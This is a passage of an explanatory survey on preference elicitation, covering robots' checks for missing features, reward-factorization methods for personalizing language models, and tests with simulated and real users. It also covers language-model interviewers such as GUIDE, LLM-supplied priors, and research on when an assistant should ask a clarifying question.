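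Milli and her co-authors also give the robot a way to check whether its list of features is complete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates how often it would have obeyed if each had been the only order it had seen. If the list is complete, it should nearly always have obeyed. If the rate is lower, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

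The underlying problem, according to Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, is that ordinary uncertainty covers which hypothesis is right but not whether any of them is. Their robot therefore also estimates how well its best hypotheses explain what the person does. If someone keeps pushing a cup closer to the table and the robot has no feature for that distance, its confidence drops under every hypothesis, and it learns little from the pushes. An earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), found that learning less from such corrections significantly reduced unintended changes to the robot's objective, but acknowledged that this doesn't identify the missing feature.

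Such checks work only if the person's behavior looks strange under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may explain the behavior fairly well with the features it has and treat the rest as noise, especially if it has many features. This complicates the advice to include extra features, because a longer list leaves out less but makes the remaining gaps harder to detect.

Suppose the holiday assistant's list includes sightseeing and concerts, but not sleep, and the exhausted traveller cancels a morning at the museum. The assistant can explain this by giving sightseeing a lower weight, so it remains confident and books a late concert. A bound or comparison query about sightseeing and concerts would only refine the wrong weights. Asking "Why did you cancel?" would probably reveal the problem, but the assistant would need to understand an answer about an attribute that isn't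 on its list.

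## Elicitation with language models, 2023–2026

Earlier programs mostly accepted a yes, a no or a choice between options, because their designers had fixed the form of the questions in advance. A language model can also interpret an explanation, such as when a traveller cancels a museum visit and says, "I'm not sleeping enough." But it still has to estimate how many hours of sightseeing an hour of sleep is worth to the traveller, which the explanation doesn't specify.

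Researchers have combined language models with elicitation in two ways. Some treat the model's responses as the options and use a few comparisons to learn what each user wants in a response. Others use the model to ask people about their preferences in other areas, such as investments, or to guess their trade-offs before the first question.

Boutilier's own work moved towards conversation and learned models of users over the same period. *Craig Boutilier's Recent Papers* lists projects from 2022 to 2024 on eliciting musical tastes, on "soft attributes" whose meaning differs between users, and on testing questioning policies on simulated users before real ones. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (2024), which he wrote with Carlos Martin, Ofer Meshi and Tuomas Sandholm, still chooses questions by EVOI but learns from data how users answer and what they value, instead of starting from an explicit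 probability model. In 2025 he co-wrote *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*.

### A reward function for each user

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns scores that predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The usual reward model gives a response the same score for every user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular response disappoints 49% of users, but one that adapted its response to the user could satisfy everyone.

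Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proposed the same remedy at about the same time. The reward that user u gets from response y to prompt x is a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

Each φ is a *reward feature*, a score that a neural network gives the response. The features are the same for everybody, and only the weights belong to the user. The method has two stages:

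1. **Learn the features.** Collect comparisons from many people, record who made each one, and fit the features and everyone's weights together.
2. **Fit a new user.** Freeze the features, ask the user for some comparisons, and find the weights that make those answers most probable.

Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response A scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.8. For a user with weights of 3 and 1, A is worth 2.9 and B is worth 1.7. Under the logistic model of mistakes, with γ set to 1, this user picks A 77% of the time, while a user with weights of 1 and 3 picks it 23% of the time. If a user picks A, the odds of the first set of weights over the second therefore increase by a factor of 3.3.

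Shenfeld and colleagues also choose which pair to show next. Their program summarizes what it has learned in a matrix:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ, summed over the comparisons so far.

Here d is the difference between the two responses' feature scores, p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first response, and β is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The program then looks for the new pair with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which is high when earlier answers give little information about which response the user would choose.

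For example, let β be 1, and suppose the user has compared four pairs that differed by 2 in detail and not at all in warmth. If both answers were equally likely each time, each comparison added ¼ × 2² = 1 to the entry for detail, raising it from 1 to 5 in total. The entry for warmth is still 1. A new pair that differs only by 1 in detail scores 1/5, and one that differs only by 1 in warmth scores 1. The program therefore asks about warmth, and the language model writes two responses that differ by 1 in warmth and not in detail. A booking program, by contrast, can only compare flights that exist or describe imaginary ones.

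Like the polyhedral methods in marketing, this rule reduces uncertainty about the weights whether or not that would change the response the user gets.

### How close this is to additive utility

The formula looks like the additive utility function from the 1970s, with reward features as local value functions and weights as scaling constants. But all users share the same local values, whereas Keeney and Raiffa's interviewer measured them separately for each person. Users can give detail different weights, but the model fits a user who prefers a medium amount of detail only if some feature, or combination of features, peaks at that amount.

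The features can also contain hidden interactions between attributes. A network computes each feature from the whole prompt and response, so a single feature could be higher for detailed medical answers and for short jokes. This makes the model more flexible than a sum over named attributes, so a good fit doesn't show that the user's preferences satisfy additive independence over any attributes a person could name.

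The individual weights often have no fixed meaning. A user with weights of 0.6 on φ₁ and 0.4 on φ₂ gives every response the same reward as a user with weights of 0.5 on φ₁ + φ₂ and 0.1 on φ₁ − φ₂. The user's choices can't show which description is right, just as they couldn't determine the entries in overlapping GAI tables. The program can predict what the user will pick, but it can't usefully ask whether the weight on the second feature is above 0.3, because the answer depends on which description is used.

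*FaST* (2025) avoids this by starting from named features, each with its own frozen scorer, and learning only the user's weights from a questionnaire. It is the closest of these methods to the classical interview, and both depend on the list of features being right.

These methods also infer strength of preference from how consistently a user chooses, not from the risks they would accept. The reward may therefore not reflect how the user feels about a type of response that is usually excellent but occasionally wrong.

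### Large gains with simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for short answers. A judge preferred personalized responses to the original model's in 77% of cases after five comparisons per user, 83% after ten, and 85% after 20. The method needed 15 well-chosen comparisons to do as well as with more than 40 random ones.

Barreto and colleagues built their simulated users from 13 measurable features, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. Each user liked or disliked each feature. After ten comparisons from each new user, the method correctly predicted about 70% of their choices, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Its advantage over one shared reward model was larger when users disagreed more. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in a prompt.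 Both models are now old, so that result may not hold for current ones.

The same paper shows how to allocate a fixed number of comparisons when learning the features. More answers from the same people reduce the error only up to a point, because those people may not represent everyone else. The bound on the error is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person, but that leaves almost no data for estimating any one person's weights.

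Later methods mainly improve the program's starting point and how it handles uncertainty. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new user in a few training steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating a user's estimated weights as exact, and uses a probability distribution instead.

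In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) also keep a distribution over a user's weights and use its average to build a model for that user. They train one copy of a language model for each of 16 to 29 named rewards, then blend the copies' parameters in proportion to the average weights. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the blend beat an equal mixture in 92% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Even perfect weights might not give the best blend, because an equal mix of two models' parameters doesn't necessarily behave halfway between the two models.

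### Much smaller gains with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of responses so that the program could learn their weights, then judged 15 more pairs without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), which is encouraging for 15 questions. But this test did not include a response adjusted to the volunteers' average taste, so some of the gain could come from changes that nearly all of them liked.

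Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate these two sources of improvement. They write each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal part, fit both, and then delete the personal part to see how much accuracy falls. They used real people's choices between model responses, from 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each and 1,029 PRISM users with far fewer.

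On Community Alignment, the full model predicted new choices about three percentage points better than the reward model it started from. Removing the model's personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and restricting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons didn't help. For new users, personal weights based on five comparisons were about a point worse than the shared weights, and even 50 comparisons gave no improvement. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted no better than another user's.

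The program can find personal tastes in some circumstances. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data. But they defined those preferences using the same 4,096 numbers that the program uses to represent each response. If those numbers leave out what distinguishes real users, the program would find the planted tastes and miss the real ones. The numbers come from a reward model that does not distinguish between users, and Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights on features of that kind did no better than a shared model.

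Eldagla and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the published code of LoRe, a closely related method. The code had formatted every rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a program could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. After the correction, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similarly small benefit from personal information in another set of real ratings. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better shared model improved them by 1.11. Participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they liked long responses, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate their individual weights well.

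The weight that users give an attribute can vary a lot between people and still be nearly useless for predicting single choices. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users put no weight on a response's judged accuracy, and that a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. Yet the average user picks a response with a perfect accuracy score over a similar one that scores 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. If choices follow the logistic formula, the user at the 75th percentile picks it 61% of the time. The best prediction for both users is that they will pick the more accurate response, and telling them apart would take hundreds of comparisons of this kind. The weight could matter more when a system chooses among very different responses.

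### Showing people what the program has inferred

Comparisons are hard to learn from because the two options differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to narrow down the possible explanations for a choice. For many pairs, the model writes reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. For each name, the program then finds the best-matching direction in its own numerical representation of the options.

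After each choice, the user sees a few of the program's conclusions in plain words and can remove or change them. Suppose someone picks a slow family drama because a favorite actor is in it. The program suggests that they love emotional films, and they can correct that immediately instead of having to reject several more dramas.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The named dimensions predicted new choices better than random dimensions did, and participants' edits improved the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles to the alternatives. These results are some of the best recent evidence from real users that language can make each answer more informative, though films and dilemmas are easier to describe than responses from a language model. Fifteen named dimensions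 covered only 6% of the variation among language model responses, compared with 14–17% in the other domains.

### GUIDE: a language model as interviewer

The second use of language models is closer to Boutilier's original problem, because the options come from a catalog. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that interviews investors and recommends a portfolio. The program scores each portfolio on dimensions such as risk tolerance and represents utility as a weighted sum of the scores. Each score is an average of catalog features, including volatility and fees, with positive or negative loadings. The program represents uncertainty about the weights as 200 possible sets, each with a probability.

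The language model lets the program accept several kinds of answer. A user can compare two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, state a rule such as a limit on risk, or write freely. A rule can express a conditional preference that a weighted sum cannot. For free text such as "I love volatility," the language model rates how strongly the statement supports or opposes each dimension, and the program shifts probability towards the sets of weights that fit the statement.

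GUIDE chooses the question expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, with some corrections. Unlike EVOI, this criterion gives a question credit for settling the order of two portfolios near the bottom, even though that doesn't improve the recommendation.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors and a catalog of 75 portfolios. A language model played each investor, answering from a hidden utility function. Over 50 runs per investor, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after the first question, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier programs, OPEN and PEBOL. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% below both.

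Most of that head start came from GUIDE's starting beliefs, drawn from a national survey of investors, and its first phase, which looks for relevant dimensions, rather than from the variety of its questions. A version that kept both features but asked only for comparisons between portfolios began at 0.279. The other kinds of question often helped in the first five turns, but later they sometimes made accurate weights less accurate. For two of the investors, the simpler version ended with lower regret.

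No human subjects took part, and the simulated investors had linear utility functions, the form GUIDE assumes. The tests therefore show how fast the program recovers weights that exist and fit its model, but not how it would handle an investor whose answers depend on the wording of the question.

### A language model's guess as the starting point

Without data on earlier users, a Bayesian program must start with a made-up distribution. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) use a language model to supply a better one. Utility weights have no natural unit, so the model estimates quantities such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs and each franc spent lowers utility by 1, each minute of travel lowers it by 0.5. After some rescaling, these numbers become the center of the program's starting distribution, which it updates as the user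 makes choices.

The tests used seven sets of choices by real people, with 100 test users from each. Six came from surveys with hypothetical options, and one recorded actual trips in London. The table shows how often the program correctly predicted a user's choice before seeing any of that user's choices. The program started from a distribution centered on zero, the language model's guess, or a distribution fitted to all the other people in the dataset. The last two used facts about the user, such as age and income. The final column shows how many people a company would have to survey to match the accuracy of the language model's guess.

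| Choice | Zero | Language model | Full survey | Survey size that matches the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, maglev or car (Switzerland) | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | about 6 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | under 6 |
| Cars (US) | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | under 2 |
| Cars (China) | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | about 3 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | under 3 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | about 65 |
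| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | about 4 |

The improvements over the zero-centered distribution range from 5 to 40 percentage points, but the largest are inflated by a weak baseline. On the Swiss and London data, that distribution did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 35% and 25%, respectively.

Arcanjo and colleagues also measured log-loss, which penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. By this measure, the guess was as useful as surveying roughly 6 to 40 users. A company that can question 50 customers would therefore do better to survey them. The guess is useful for a new product's first few customers, and it requires only one call to a small language model per user.

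It also saves each user fewer questions than the table might suggest. On the London, electric-car and beer data, the zero-centered program caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. On three other datasets, an advantage of two to four points remained at the end.

On most datasets, the language model's guess was almost as useful when it had only a description of the task as when it also had facts about the user. It was therefore contributing more general knowledge about travellers or car buyers than insight into one person. The model was also badly overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the program could learn from choices at a normal speed, so they set the spread themselves.

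They also tried giving the language model the user's past choices and letting it predict the next one directly. Direct prediction was never significantly better than updating explicit weights and was up to 18 points less accurate. The main tests used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can ask anything also needs to know when to stop. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study an assistant that has to get n yes-or-no details right, such as the features of a travel plan. It asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If B guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

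n − k − B.

The assistant loses one unit for each question and one for each wrong guess. Asking about a detail guarantees that the assistant gets it right, but a guess would be wrong at most half the time. A question that settles only its own detail therefore loses at least half a unit on average compared with guessing. A question is worth asking only if the answer improves the guesses about other details enough to make up for this loss.

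In the model, each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as thrifty and luxury travellers. Each of the user's preferences differs from the group's usual one with probability p. The table shows the formula's results for ten details.

| Groups | p | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 5.00 | **7.38** | 6.56 |
| Equal | 40% | **5.00** | 4.68 | 4.16 |
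| 90% thrifty, 10% luxurious | 10% | **8.20** | 7.38 | 7.02 |

In the first row, one answer usually reveals the group, and the assistant then guesses each remaining detail correctly 82% of the time. A second answer uses another unit without improving the guesses on average. In the second row, a person's group is too weak a guide to their details to justify even one question.

The last row has the highest average without any questions, but on average nine details out of ten are right for a thrifty traveller and only one is right for a luxurious one. Park and colleagues therefore also consider objectives that give more weight to the users who do worst. They tested these objectives on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the assistant had to work out which two each person liked best and each question carried a penalty of 0.3. Four questions gave the highest average utility. With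 a strong enough aversion to inequality, asking about all ten kinds was best.

This simplifies Boutilier's 2002 trade-off between the burden of a question and the loss from a poor decision. It assumes that the assistant knows the distribution of tastes exactly and that every question is equally tiresome. Users may also care what kind of question they are asked. In a preliminary study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people favored questions about attributes early in a conversation, but only 21% considered such questions sufficient throughout.

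Current language models don't reliably apply the basic rule that a question is useless if every answer leads to the same action. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested this with 4,320 computer-generated problems and no users. In one kind of problem, a group is choosing an apartment and one preference is unknown, but the same apartment is best either way. GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision in 321 problems, and in 303 of them it should have acted. Claude 5 Sonnet made the wrong decision in 551 problems, and in 468 of them it should have acted.

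The wording of the task caused some of the errors. Li and colleagues used 540 pairs of similar problems. In each pair, one problem required a question or a change to the request, and the other did not. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 77% of pairs under the original instructions and 98% when the instructions specified exactly what each kind of answer must contain.

### What a conversation leaves unsettled

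Language models make elicitation easier. A user's opening message can replace the first few questions, and the program can write new options to compare instead of searching a catalog. But people's descriptions of what they want are an unreliable guide to the weights. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people who said that a quality mattered to them favored responses from models that others saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on measurements of that quality in the text. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to their ratings.

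In the heart-transplant study, participants compared the results of different policies and could explain their choices in their own words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave several language-model methods both the choices and the explanations, but none predicted better than the linear utility function fitted to the choices alone. A linear function can also serve directly as the objective for optimizing a policy. Measured by the participants' combined utility function, the current US policy achieves 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and the policy that Zilberstein and colleagues optimized achieves 95%.

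Free-form answers could help most with identifying missing attributes. GUIDE detects concerns that none of its dimensions cover and proposes new dimensions during the interview. It accepts a new dimension only if it can calculate it from features already in the catalog, because otherwise it couldn't score the portfolios. A flight assistant built this way could add "avoids night landings", since it has every arrival time. If a traveller wants to be on the same flight as a friend, the assistant can interpret the request but can't use it to score flights until someone enters which flight the friend has booked.
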